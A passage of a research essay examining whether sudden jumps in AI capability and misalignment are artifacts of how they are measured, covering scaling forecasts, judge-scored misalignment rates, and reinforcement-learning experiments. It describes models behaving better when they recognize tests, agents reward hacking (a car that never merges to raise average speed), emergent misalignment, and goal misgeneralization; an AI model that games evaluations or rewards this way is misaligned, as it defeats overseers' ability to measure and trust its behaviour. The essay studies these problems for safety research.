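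The fit used checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model that scored at or near chance on four tasks. Snell and colleagues then measured the actual E using models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. All four predictions were within 0.1 nats of it (nats are the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural). They also left out the strongest checkpoints to test how early they could have made a successful prediction. On MMLU, they could have done so with 4.3 times less compute than the first model with the ability used. The factor was 3.9 on GSM8K and only about 2 on the other two tasks.

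A tolerance of 0.1 nats allows a large error in model size. Snell and colleagues also forecast when larger versions of Meta's LLaMA 2 would begin to solve APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. All three existing versions scored below 0.2%. The forecast was about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but they had no model of that size to check it on. Going from 70 billion parameters, the size of the largest existing version, to 325 billion lowers the loss by about 0.15 nats. An error of 0.1 nats at that scale therefore corresponds to an error of nearly a factor of three in model size.

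van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, give models part of the answer instead of extra training. They either show the beginning of a worked solution, show the whole solution with some words hidden, or combine the model's scores for each next token with those of a stronger model. Accuracy rises smoothly with the amount of help, even in models that score almost nothing without it. A larger hint also has much the same effect as a larger model, so one formula can cover both:

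accuracy ≈ σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)

Here C is the logarithm of compute or model size, H is the amount of help, σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and the βs are fitted constants. The full version also has an adjustable floor and ceiling. To forecast a large model's ordinary score, they fit the formula to small models with many levels of help, then set H to zero.

With the stronger model's help, they used this to forecast GSM8K accuracy in Delphi, a family of openly available models trained at many levels of compute. They used models trained with up to 10^20 operations to forecast the score of a model trained with a thousand times more compute. The forecast was within 3 percentage points of the true score of 25.9%, while a standard curve fitted to the same models' ordinary scores was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints cut the median error from 21 points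 to 4.3. In one case, the standard curve predicted nearly 100% for a model that scored 12%.

This is the best evidence so far that small models contain enough information to forecast a steep rise, and it is much stronger than what Wei had in 2023. However, with only one seed at each level of compute, the average error on Delphi rose from 3.3 points to 10.2, which is consistent with Baherwani and colleagues' finding that abilities appear at different times in different runs. The method also needs a verified, readable solution to each problem, so Barak's objection applies wherever nobody has one.

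In their main tests, van Adrichem and colleagues also left out cases in which every model in a family scored zero, reasoning that predicting another zero is trivial. These cases matter for an early-warning system because they would show whether the method predicts rises that never happen.

Their ranking experiment bears more directly on smooth metrics. They took seven models that all scored between 1.7% and 3.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of questions, and ranked them by a continuous metric, the probability they gave to the reference solutions. This ranking's agreement with the true order was −0.05, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For a similar group on AIME, a mathematics competition, it was 0.33. The test was demanding because the models were nearly equal in ability. The true order on Humanity's Last Exam also changed when a model got credit for succeeding once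 in many attempts. Still, these were weak models near the bottom of the curve, where we would most want a smooth metric to be informative.

### How often forecasts work

A few successful forecasts do not show how common predictable tasks are. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had related performance to loss. Only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. The others got worse with scale, changed direction, showed no trend, were too noisy, or improved suddenly.

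The same task could also give different results in two studies. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another. The studies used different numbers of answer choices, among other differences. Even changing the text used to measure the loss could reverse which of two training datasets seemed to produce the better models.

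The 39% figure depends on a strict standard, because Lourie and colleagues counted a task as predictable only if a transformation of the loss gave a straight line. They counted S-shaped curves as irregular, although van Adrichem and colleagues later forecast several of them. The figure is therefore a good reason to be cautious about fitting straight lines, but it doesn't mean that the other 61% of tasks are unpredictable.

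Later methods use more flexible curves or narrower conditions. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that the logarithm of accuracy follows a simple power law in training compute if the ratio of training tokens to parameters stays fixed. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the formula with a neural network that predicts a model's later accuracy from its past accuracy and its losses on individual tokens. The network's average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves.

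An average like that can hide the failures at issue here. If a method missed a 40-point jump on each of two tasks out of the 66 and predicted the rest perfectly, its average error would be only 1.2 points. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that most existing methods also need either a family of models at several scales or benchmark scores that are already well above trivial. A developer with a new architecture may have neither. In its summary of the field, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) states that well-chosen metrics reduce the irregularity but don't eliminate it, and that pre-training loss corresponds closely to capability as long as the training data stays the same.

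### Warnings during a training run

A developer could also look for warnings while a single model trains. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) scores such warnings on how early they come and how often they are false. Howe trained 30 two-layer networks on an artificial language, varying only the seed, and tried to predict when each would learn to continue repeated sequences, the ability that induction heads provide.

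An internal change gave the best warning in this experiment. Induction depends on an earlier attention head that attends to the previous token, and this head formed a median of 975 steps before the ability appeared, or about 15% of the training run. The smooth measures gave little or no warning. A threshold on the training loss ranked the runs equally well by when the ability appeared, but it typically gave only 50 steps' notice, even though Howe chose the threshold with hindsight. The small, gradual gains in copying before the sudden rise had almost no correlation with its timing (−0.03).

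To count false alarms, Howe also built networks in which the ability could not form. There were no false alarms in the original language. In a second language, where looking at the previous token was useful for other reasons, the alarm went off in all ten blocked runs. All the false alarms disappeared when Howe also required an early improvement in copying at the same time as the internal change.

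These results come from tiny networks and a single-author preprint, so the exact numbers may not carry over to larger models. The method also requires knowing in advance which internal structure a capability depends on. Researchers had worked this out for induction heads years earlier, but deception or situational awareness may not have one identifiable precursor.

### Two benchmarks in 2026

Recent frontier models seem to show a smooth metric beside a sudden one. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organization Epoch AI, has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and reached 167 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. On ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, the best score rose from 0.5% in March to 30% in July and 62.7% in September.

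The two numbers are calculated very differently. Epoch combines results from many benchmarks by giving each model one capability value and each benchmark a difficulty and a steepness. A model's expected score on a benchmark is then an S-shaped function of the difference between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty. ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI agent into unfamiliar games without instructions and compares the number of actions it needs with a human baseline. It squares the ratio of baseline actions to the agent's actions, so an agent that takes ten times as many actions as the baseline to finish a level scores 1% on that level. An agent that doesn't finish the level scores zero on it.

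Squaring exaggerates the rise, but probably doesn't account for most of it. If every level had the same score, taking the square root would turn 0.5% and 62.7% into 7% and 79%, which is still an elevenfold increase. An S-shaped curve fits better. The log-odds of the three scores are about −5.3, −0.8 and 0.5, so they rose by about 1 a month both in the roughly four months to 24 July and in the six weeks to 3 September. Steady progress could produce this pattern, but so could a sudden gain in the spring. We can't tell which happened from only three scores, especially since they come from models by two developers.

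The steady index also doesn't show that the rise on ARC-AGI-3 is a metric artifact, because the index covers many other tasks and a real jump in one skill would barely move it. Showing an artifact would require scoring the same attempts at the same games in two ways, as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo did with GPT-3's arithmetic. The ARC-AGI-3 score also depends on the set-up around the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, and on the same day it scored 99.9% with software that managed its context using features designed by OpenAI.

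The index would not have given much warning in March either. Predicting ARC-AGI-3 scores from a forecast of general capability would have required knowing the test's difficulty and steepness, but many different pairs of those values fit scores that are all below 1%.

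## Do alignment metrics produce the same artifacts?

Alignment metrics can produce the same artifacts as capability metrics because many of them also reduce a matter of degree to a yes or no. Recent experiments usually measure a judged misalignment rate, the share of a model's answers that another language model scores as bad enough to pass a cutoff. The cutoff can make a gradual decline look sudden, and a judge that gives only a few round-number scores can move the rate by 15 percentage points even when the answers stay the same. Smoother measures exist, but they are harder to interpret than those for arithmetic.

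### The cutoff at 30

Much of the evidence comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad data can make it behave badly on unrelated questions. The term doesn't refer to abilities that appear as models grow. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. After they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code, it suggested violence as a way to make quick money.

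To measure the effect, researchers ask the fine-tuned model open-ended questions, such as what it would do as world leader. A judge model gives each answer two scores from 0 to 100, one for alignment and one for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if its alignment score is under 30 and its coherence score is above 50 (some researchers also accept exactly 50). The coherence rule keeps gibberish from counting as misaligned. Saxena (2026) followed this procedure in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, with eight questions and 50 answers to each.

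The table shows how the cutoff affects the results for four invented models whose average alignment scores fall in equal steps. Each model's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points, and all the answers are coherent.

| Average score | Rate with a cutoff of 20 | Rate with a cutoff of 30 | Rate with a cutoff of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 60 | 0.4% | 2% | 9% |
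| 45 | 5% | 16% | 37% |
| 30 | 25% | 50% | 75% |

With the usual cutoff, the rate rises by 2 percentage points, then 14, then 34, although the average score falls by 15 points each time. On a test with 400 answers, the first model would more likely than not give no misaligned answers. A researcher who plotted only the rates might conclude that misalignment had emerged at the third model.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a real curve with this shape. Nadaf found a pattern of internal activity in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that distinguished speaking as a reckless adviser from speaking as a careful one, then added it to the model's activity in increasing doses. The misalignment rate rose from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and then 45.4%. If the scores followed a bell curve of constant width, the last four rates would put the average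 score about 2.7, 1.6, 0.8 and 0.1 standard deviations above the cutoff. The average would have fallen no faster at higher doses than at lower ones, so the cutoff alone would explain why the misalignment rate rose faster at higher doses. However, the 0.3% is only a couple of answers out of 700, so the 2.7 is uncertain.

The argument also depends on many answers scoring near the cutoff. If every answer scored about 90 or about 10, any cutoff in between would give the same rate. A sudden rise in the rate would then mean a sudden rise in the share of bad answers.

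### Judges that write round numbers

Judges tend to make the problem worse by using few distinct scores. Nadaf's judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, gave only about ten different alignment scores. Nadaf concludes that a rate with a cutoff of 30 mostly measures how often the judge gave one particular score.

Suppose a judge rounds every score to the nearest ten. If only scores under 30 count as misaligned, the real cutoff is 25, because an answer that deserves 27 gets a 30. If a score of exactly 30 also counts, the real cutoff is 35. For the model in the table that averages 45, the first rule gives a misalignment rate of 9% and the second gives 25%, compared with 16% without rounding.

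Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found an effect of this size in real answers. They used GPT-4o mini to score answers from a model that other researchers had fine-tuned on a legal dataset. The misalignment rate was 26.87% when a score of exactly 30 did not count as misaligned and 42.00% when it did, so about 15% of the answers scored exactly 30, the cutoff.

They then replaced the number the judge wrote with an average of the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probabilities. If a judge gives a probability of 0.5 to 20, 0.3 to 30 and 0.2 to 40, the weighted score is 27. With weighted scores, the rate was 32.71% under either rule, because almost no score was exactly 30. Weighting removes the rounding but keeps the cutoff, so a smooth decline in scores can still produce a steep rise in the rate.

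Not every judge model can provide weighted scores. Some models write 85 as two tokens, 8 and 5, so the probabilities for the first token reveal only the first digit. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) also had to rule out many of OpenAI's newer models as judges because they return too few token probabilities or none.

The measured rate of misalignment also depends on the judge model. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a model on unpopular tastes in art, music and architecture, then scored its answers with two judges. The misalignment rate was 3.72% with GPT-4o mini and 8.02% with GPT-5 mini. A team that upgraded its judge halfway through a series of models could therefore record a false doubling of misalignment. Gupta and colleagues recommend using these rates only for comparisons within one set-up.

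The training data in that experiment contained nothing harmful, yet with weighted scores, 5.88% of the coherent answers counted as misaligned. Another group's models had reached 4.01% after training on deliberately bad code. Interpreting these rates requires a baseline from a model with little wrong with it. Guessing on a four-option exam gives 25%, but nobody can calculate the baseline for misalignment, so researchers have to measure it. The baseline also depends on which harmless data they use. When Domingues and colleagues trained models on ordinary good answers, misalignment barely rose. A rate of 5% may therefore mean that strange data has disrupted the model's behavior, not that the model has learned to be malicious.

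### Do results survive a change of threshold?

Domingues and colleagues cite these problems as a reason to test their own cutoffs. Their benchmark, EMERGE, has 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and ranked the models by how much worse they became. They then repeated the ranking with alignment cutoffs from 10 to 50 and coherence cutoffs of 30, 50 and 70.

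The average rank correlation with the standard ranking was 0.984 across the 15 combinations. The lowest was 0.976, which for eight models means that two adjacent models swapped places. With the usual coherence cutoff, the ranking was identical at alignment cutoffs of 20 and 30, and one pair swapped at 40.

A stable ranking does not rule out a metric artifact, because rescaling can change the shape of a curve without changing the models' order. The four invented models above are in the same order at all three cutoffs, yet misalignment seems to start rising sharply one model earlier with a cutoff of 40 than with a cutoff of 20.

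The size of the changes is better evidence. For seven of the eight models, the average increase in misalignment varied little across the 15 combinations, with a standard deviation of 3% to 12% of the mean. In the bell-curve example, by contrast, moving the cutoff from 20 to 40 makes the third model's rate nearly eight times higher. So most answers on EMERGE probably score well away from the cutoff. One likely reason is that its judges get a specific description of each behaviour, whereas Gupta and colleagues' judge had to rate how well an answer fits "human values". The cutoff is therefore a serious problem on some tests and a small one on others, and a histogram of the scores would usually show which.

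Even with robust cutoffs, a judge can be wrong, and two judges that make the same mistakes will agree with each other. EMERGE's two judges agreed well, with a kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Their agreement with a human annotator was only about 0.6, and on deception it was 0.44 for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Difficult cases were overrepresented among the human labels, but that doesn't seem to explain the low agreement. When Domingues and colleagues took the labels they had used to choose the judges and reweighted them to match the overall mix of answers, agreement fell for both judges.

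EMERGE also rescales its results in a way that matters for comparisons. Domingues and colleagues divide each increase by the room the model had left to get worse:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

On the deception items, Gemma 4 31B's rate rose by an average of 12 percentage points from 70%, and Qwen3-32B's rose by 14 from 57%. Qwen's increase is larger in percentage points, but Gemma's is larger after rescaling to account for the starting rates (0.43 versus 0.33).

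Researchers can also introduce a cutoff when they summarize their results. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) studies methods that train a model to agree with itself across related prompts or repeated samples. Because the effects varied so much between runs, the paper mainly reports the share of runs in which misalignment fell. In a control condition, where models trained on their own answers with no selection, emergent misalignment fell in 80% of runs. The average fall was only 0.8 percentage points, so someone who read just the first number would probably imagine a much larger effect.

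### Capable models get more chances to misbehave

A misalignment rate also depends on which answers are included in the denominator. At the next dose in Nadaf's experiment, the rate fell because most answers had become incoherent, and incoherent answers count as not misaligned. Of the answers that were still coherent, 87% were misaligned. If 20 of 100 answers were coherent, for example, the rate over all 100 would be about 17%.

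Growing capability can instead raise the measured misalignment rate. Suppose 10% of a model's coherent answers are misaligned at every size, but the share of coherent answers grows from 20% to 90%. Misaligned answers then rise from 2% to 9% of all answers. Dividing by only the coherent answers avoids this, but it compares models on different selections of answers.

The effect is larger for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps. For example, an agent might attempt up to 20 steps and stop at the first one it fails. Each attempted step has a 2% chance of a violation, such as opening a file the agent has no permission to read, and a violation does not end the episode. If K is the number of steps attempted, the chance of at least one violation is the average of 1 − 0.98^K over all episodes. The table shows how this probability depends on the agent's competence, meaning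 its chance of succeeding at each step.

| Success per step | Average steps attempted | Tasks completed | Episodes with a violation | Violations per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4.9 | 1% | 9% | 8.6 |
| 0.90 | 8.8 | 12% | 16% | 1.4 |
| 0.95 | 12.8 | 36% | 22% | 0.7 |
| 0.99 | 18.2 | 82% | 30% | 0.4 |

The share of episodes with a violation more than triples, even though the agent's behaviour at each step stays the same, because a competent agent keeps going for longer and has more chances to commit one. Longer tasks would exaggerate the difference. An agent that never failed would commit at least one violation in 33% of 20-step episodes and 87% of 100-step episodes.

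The increase in risk per episode is real and should matter to a company that runs a fixed number of episodes a day, but it is not evidence that the agent has become less aligned. A company that needs a fixed number of tasks completed would see fewer violations with the better agent, because the weaker one fails so often that it commits more than eight violations for each task it finishes. Researchers testing for a sharp left turn could report any of these three trends from the same agents.

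Of these measures, the rate of violations per attempted step is the closest to the agent's disposition. But a competent agent may reach later steps where it has access to more systems and more serious violations become possible. Its rate per step would then rise with competence, even if a weaker agent would have done the same in its place.

### Can log-probabilities replace the judge?

For tests like three-digit addition, the natural remedy for a harsh metric is the probability of the right answer. Nadaf uses a similar measure for misalignment, called a log-probability margin. For each of 75 prompts, Nadaf collected between one and three pairs of answers of roughly similar length, making 195 pairs in all. In each pair, the judge had rated one answer as misaligned and the other as aligned. The margin compares how probable the model under test finds them:

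margin = average of [log p(misaligned answer) − log p(aligned answer)]

This measure has no cutoff, and it can rise long before the model writes anything bad. The judge still has some influence, because it chose which answers went into the pairs.

The results show why the second term is necessary. Nadaf trained one model on bad data from four domains and another on an equally large and varied mixture of harmless data. The judge rated 26.9% of the first model's answers as misaligned, but only 1.0% of the second's. The log-probability of the misaligned answers nevertheless rose by similar amounts, 128.2 nats with the bad data and 115.2 with the harmless data. The aligned answers had become more probable too, and subtracting their increase leaves a difference of only 6.3 nats between the two models. Du and colleagues had noticed the same effect on multiple-choice tests, where wrong options become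 more probable along with right ones.

The subtraction can also reverse a finding. Nadaf compared a model trained on all four domains at once with one made by training on each domain separately and adding up the weight changes. Joint training raised the log-probability of the misaligned answers by 12.6 nats more, but raised the margin by 9.2 nats less. The effect's direction depends on which measure is used, even though both are continuous.

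There is a deeper reason why the margin cannot do for alignment what log-probability does for arithmetic. The right answer to 347 + 285 is 632, so the probability of writing 632 is the success rate. A model can misbehave in countless ways, and its misalignment rate is the sum over all of them:

misalignment rate = sum of p(answer) over every misaligned answer

One scripted answer is a tiny part of this sum. If an answer has 100 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.3, the probability of the whole answer is about 1 in 10^52. That answer could become a billion times more probable and the model would still practically never write it. The model could also misbehave often using different wording. We therefore can't infer from a smooth rise in the margin how often the model misbehaves, or when it will start.

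The margin is still useful for narrow comparisons. Betley and colleagues had found that insecure code made models broadly misaligned, but that the same code presented as teaching material mostly did not. This difference did not appear in the judge's scores for Nadaf's fine-tuned models, which gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after the teaching version. Nadaf then calculated how far the first update of training would move the margin. Insecure code moved it slightly further towards misalignment than the teaching version did, on 69% of the prompts. But harmless chat data moved it further than insecure code did, so such comparisons are only informative when the training texts are nearly identical.

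### Alignment has no answer key

Even with a perfect judge, researchers would still have to decide which questions to ask and which behaviours to count. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight questions they had selected, but in only 6% of samples on a set of 48 questions.

A single misalignment rate can also hide changes in behaviour. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical misalignment rates on the eight questions. In a typical pair, the models differed by 0.28 on at least one of EMERGE's eight behaviours, four times what the random choice of test items would produce. Fine-tuning on insecure code gave an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the eight questions, yet discrimination on EMERGE rose by 0.18. A rate that stays at zero may therefore mean only that the questions did not cover the behaviour that changed.

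Different measures of alignment can move in opposite directions, so whether training appears to improve alignment can depend on which test the researcher chooses. In Africa and Mani's experiments, consistency training reduced emergent misalignment in 72% of the runs on models that had it. But on StrongREJECT, a test of whether models comply with harmful requests, average scores across all their experiments rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and 489 of 494 runs got worse.

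Some alignment tests have an answer key. To measure sycophancy, Africa and Mani had a user claim that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8, when it is 6. A model that agrees is wrong, so the arguments about exact match apply to this test almost unchanged. Other tests seem to have a key but leave out information the model needs. In Gupta and colleagues' audit of DeceptionBench, 27 of 150 scenarios had at least one prompt that omitted the fact that would make an answer deceptive. One prompt asks the model to advertise guaranteed overseas internships. Only the judge is told that the internships do not exist, so a model that follows instructions well would look dishonest.

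### Models that recognize tests

A model that cannot add will fail an arithmetic test whether or not it detects that it is being tested. An alignment test is less robust because it measures what a model tends to do, out of everything it can do. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its score will not describe its behaviour elsewhere.

Suppose a model recognizes a share q of the test prompts. If its misalignment rate is t on prompts it recognizes and d on those it doesn't, the test result is:

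measured rate = q × t + (1 − q) × d

Suppose a model misbehaves on 1% of the prompts it recognizes as tests (t) and 20% of the prompts it doesn't (d). As the share of test prompts it recognizes (q) rises from 10% to 50% to 90%, the measured rate of misbehavior falls from 18.1% to 10.5% to 2.9%, with no improvement in how the model behaves outside tests. If the ability to recognize tests arrived suddenly, alignment would seem to improve suddenly. This is one way alignment scores could rise before a sharp left turn, as Soares expects them to. Neither weighted judge scores nor a log-probability margin would correct the error, since both would still use the prompts the model had recognized.

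Saxena's experiments show how large such a gap can be, although the models were responding to a formatting instruction and not to signs of a test. Saxena fine-tuned three models only on harmful medical advice, and every training prompt included an instruction to put the answer between start and end tags. On the eight standard questions, the models gave misaligned answers 0.0% to 1.0% of the time. Adding the formatting instruction raised the rates to 12.2%–22.8%. More samples of the standard questions would only have measured the near-zero rate more precisely. The separation was weaker for models trained on risky financial advice, where one model reached 16% without the instruction and 40% with it.

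It is hard to establish that a model has recognized a test. Gupta and colleagues argue that researchers should treat this as a hypothesis that needs independent evidence, and not infer it from the behaviour it is meant to explain. Otherwise, someone could dismiss any good result by claiming that the model had recognized the test. Researchers could look for independent evidence by keeping the request the same and changing only the details that mark it as a test, but a change in behaviour might still come from the new wording. When Saxena paraphrased the formatting instruction, one model's misalignment rate fell from 21.8% to about half that.

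## Can the choice of metric create a gap between capability and alignment?

Suppose a developer gives an agent a new kind of work. The share of tasks it completes falls from 99% to 95%, and the share it carries out safely falls from 90% to 70%. Whether capability or alignment appears to have declined more depends on how the developer measures the two changes. In percentage points, alignment declined much more, as someone worried about a sharp left turn would expect, but another measure can reverse the comparison.

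| Measure of the change | Capability | Safe behaviour | Which got worse by more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points lost | 4 | 20 | Safety |
| Share of successes lost | 4% | 22% | Safety |
| Growth in failures | 5 times | 3 times | Capability |
| Fall in log-odds | 1.65 | 1.35 | Capability |

The 20-point loss matters to the people who use the agent, whatever the log-odds are. Over 1,000 tasks, they would see 200 more unsafe tasks and only 40 more failures. But a sharp left turn would be a change in the model itself, and these percentages can't show that one occurred, because both scores fell and the size of each drop depends on the scale.

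### Removable interactions

Psychologists have known about this problem for decades. *On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) describes an imaginary memory experiment in which people recall items after 5 or 20 seconds, under two conditions. Recall gets worse with time in both conditions, but it falls further in the second. Forgetting is a loss of stored information, which nobody observes directly, and the chance of a correct answer is some unknown function of that information. So the larger drop in recall doesn't show that people forget faster in the second condition. Loftus draws four possible functions. Under two, people lose information faster in the second condition. Under another, they lose it equally fast in both, and under the last, they lose it faster in the first.

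Statisticians say that two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the other, as the effect of time depends on the condition here. An interaction is removable if some increasing rescaling of the score would make it disappear. Loftus argues that if we know only that the score rises with the underlying quantity, we can interpret an interaction only when it is a crossover, meaning that the order of the results under one factor depends on the other. In *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) classified 66 interactions from a year's issues of a psychology journal on ageing. Only four were clearly impossible to remove by rescaling.

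Loftus analysed one variable, recall, under different conditions. Extending his analysis to capability and alignment is an inference, and it leads to a stricter rule. Because these are different variables, a researcher can rescale one without the other, so even a crossing of the two lines may mean nothing. For example, the lines cross if capability falls from 80% to 75% while safe behaviour falls from 90% to 60%. With a harder capability test, the capability score might have fallen from 50% to 45%, and the lines would not have crossed.

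Rescaling doesn't change whether a score rises or falls, so if capability rises while alignment falls, this is true on every scale. If both rise or both fall, some rescaling will make the two changes equal. Testing more model sizes doesn't solve this on its own. Suppose that across three model sizes, capability goes 99%, 97%, 95% and safety goes 90%, 85%, 70%. Rescaling capability so that 99 becomes 90, 97 becomes 85 and 95 becomes 70 makes the curves identical.

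If capability stays exactly the same while alignment falls, the gap is harder to attribute to the metric, because no rescaling can turn a flat line into a falling one. But Wagenmakers and colleagues call such interactions "borderline nonremovable", because a flat line may only mean that the test was too easy or too hard to detect a change. A fall of 1.35 in log-odds takes safe behaviour from 90% to 70%, but a capability score only from 99.9% to 99.6%. On a test with 400 questions, that is about one extra mistake, so a researcher could easily conclude that only alignment had fallen.

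### Agents that earn more proxy reward and less true reward

The best-known experiment that compares the two directions comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. Developers often can't write down exactly what they want, so they reward something similar, called a proxy. Reward hacking is when the agent earns a high proxy reward by doing something the developers didn't want.

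Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), built four simulated environments: traffic control, COVID response, blood glucose management, and the Atari game Riverraid. For each, they defined a true reward and at least one flawed proxy, nine proxies in all. Some proxies gave the wrong weight to part of the goal, and others replaced it with a related quantity. They trained agents on the proxies and scored them on both the proxy and the true reward. They varied the agents' capability by changing network size, training length, action precision and observation noise. The largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the environment.

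For five of the nine proxies, more capable agents did worse on the true reward. For four of these five, Pan and colleagues report a phase transition, which they define as a capability threshold where the agent's behaviour changes qualitatively and the true reward drops sharply.

Their main example is a car merging onto a highway. The trained network controls the merging car, and a model of human drivers controls the others. The network observes the positions and speeds of nearby cars and chooses its own car's acceleration. The true goal is a short average commute, but the network is rewarded for a high average speed, a proxy that sounds equivalent. Agents with small networks merged, which slowed down the many cars already on the highway. Agents with larger networks avoided this slowdown by stopping their car so that it never merged. This raised the average speed but lengthened the average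 commute, because the stopped car was stuck.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Ten cars have to travel 10 kilometres. If the tenth car merges, they all drive at 50 km/h and take 12 minutes. If it holds back, the other nine drive at 60 km/h and take 10 minutes, while the tenth averages 5 km/h and takes two hours. Holding back therefore raises the average speed from 50 to 54.5 km/h, but it also lengthens the average commute from 12 to 21 minutes.

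Proxy reward rose while true reward fell, so no increasing rescaling of the two curves can remove the gap. This is much better evidence of a real separation than two scores that fall by different amounts. The two rewards did not move in opposite directions for every rise in capability, though. In the borderline case, Pan and colleagues gave agents finer control over their actions, and proxy reward stayed about the same while true reward fell.

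The test of opposite directions also has a loophole, because rescaling each result before averaging can reverse the direction of a change, even though rescaling the average itself can't. If an agent's true rewards in two episodes go from 5 and 5 to 0 and 9, their average falls from 5 to 4.5, while the average of their squares rises from 25 to 40.5. The same thing happens on the highway. For a single car on a fixed route, speed and commute time are the same measurement on two scales, since time is distance divided by speed. The two rewards conflict only because each is an average over many cars. A researcher therefore needs a reason for averaging the true reward in a particular way. On the highway, there is a good reason to average commute times, because a traffic system that leaves a car stranded has failed.

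### Were the four transitions sudden?

The usual sources of a metric artifact don't explain the stopped car. Commute time has no pass/fail threshold, and merging and stopping are different strategies that an observer could tell apart without computing any reward. But commute time, though continuous, rises more steeply the slower a car is already going. Over 10 kilometres, slowing from 50 to 45 km/h adds 80 seconds to a car's commute, while slowing from 10 to 5 km/h adds an hour. If each larger network had held its car back only a little more than the last, the average commute could still have risen steeply. Plotting the merging car's speed against network size would help show whether its behaviour changed gradually or abruptly.

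The spacing of the networks also matters. Pan and colleagues' benchmark for detecting misaligned agents lists 10 to 23 agents per task. If those are the agents behind the curves, with one at each size and the sizes evenly spaced, neighbouring networks differ in size by a factor of 1.2 to 2.8, far smaller than the 26-fold gap in the GPT-3 results. That is close enough to place a change within a fairly narrow range of sizes, but not to tell a jump from a steep rise.

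The evidence is weakest on training seeds, because the paper doesn't report how many were used. The benchmark scores each agent over 5 or 32 simulated episodes, which reduces the effect of chance in the traffic but not in training. The repeated runs on 40-digit addition showed that networks of the same size can end up in separate clusters, and merging and stopping are distinct strategies that could form such clusters. If the chance that a run learns to stop were 10%, 30%, 70% and 90% at four successive sizes, a chart with one run per size would show a single switch from merging to stopping 74% of the time.

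A sharp switch could also come from the way an agent chooses between actions. Suppose it expects an average speed of 50 km/h if it merges, and its estimate for stopping rises from 49 to 51 as the network grows. If it always picks the option with the higher estimate, it will switch from merging to stopping as soon as the second estimate passes the first. A threshold metric can produce a similar jump, but here the threshold is in the agent, so the car's behaviour really does change. A smooth measurement of the agent's estimates might have given some warning that the record of its behaviour would not.

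The experiment is strong evidence that greater capability can make an agent worse by its developers' standards, but much weaker evidence that the change comes suddenly. It matches one part of the sharp left turn, because a reward function that produced good behaviour in weak agents failed with stronger ones. It doesn't show the other part, in which capabilities generalize across many domains, because each agent learned to act in a single simulation.

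### An agent that stays competent and pursues the wrong target

In the highway experiment, the developers rewarded the wrong thing, whereas Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that learned the wrong goal from a correct reward. They trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels of CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward and was always at the right-hand end of the level.

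They then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had apparently learned to go right, which earned the same reward in training. To check this, the researchers made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, so it wasn't aiming for the wall. The behaviour was consistent across several seeds.

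Langosco and colleagues counted two outcomes. In a capability failure, the agent dies or gets stuck. In a goal failure, it misses the coin and reaches the end of the level. They counted capability failures on levels like those used in training and goal failures on altered levels, so the first count provides little evidence about competence after the change. But an agent can't reach the end of an altered level without using its skills, so every goal failure also demonstrates competence. This gap between capability and alignment therefore doesn't depend on comparing the slopes of two curves.

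They also define the difference without using a success rate. A policy (the rule by which an agent chooses its actions) has misgeneralized its goal if two conditions hold:

test reward is low, and p(path | agent) > p(path | device)

The first probability is how likely the agent's path would be if it were pursuing some goal, and the second is how likely the path would be if it were following fixed reactions to what is in front of it. In a small grid world, the negative log-probabilities (lower means more likely) were 14.1 and 30 for an agent that navigated to the wrong place, so a goal explained its path far better. For an agent that mostly wandered at random, they were 72 and 69. Comparing the two probabilities puts competence on a continuous scale, but the calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments, and the researchers did not use it for CoinRun.

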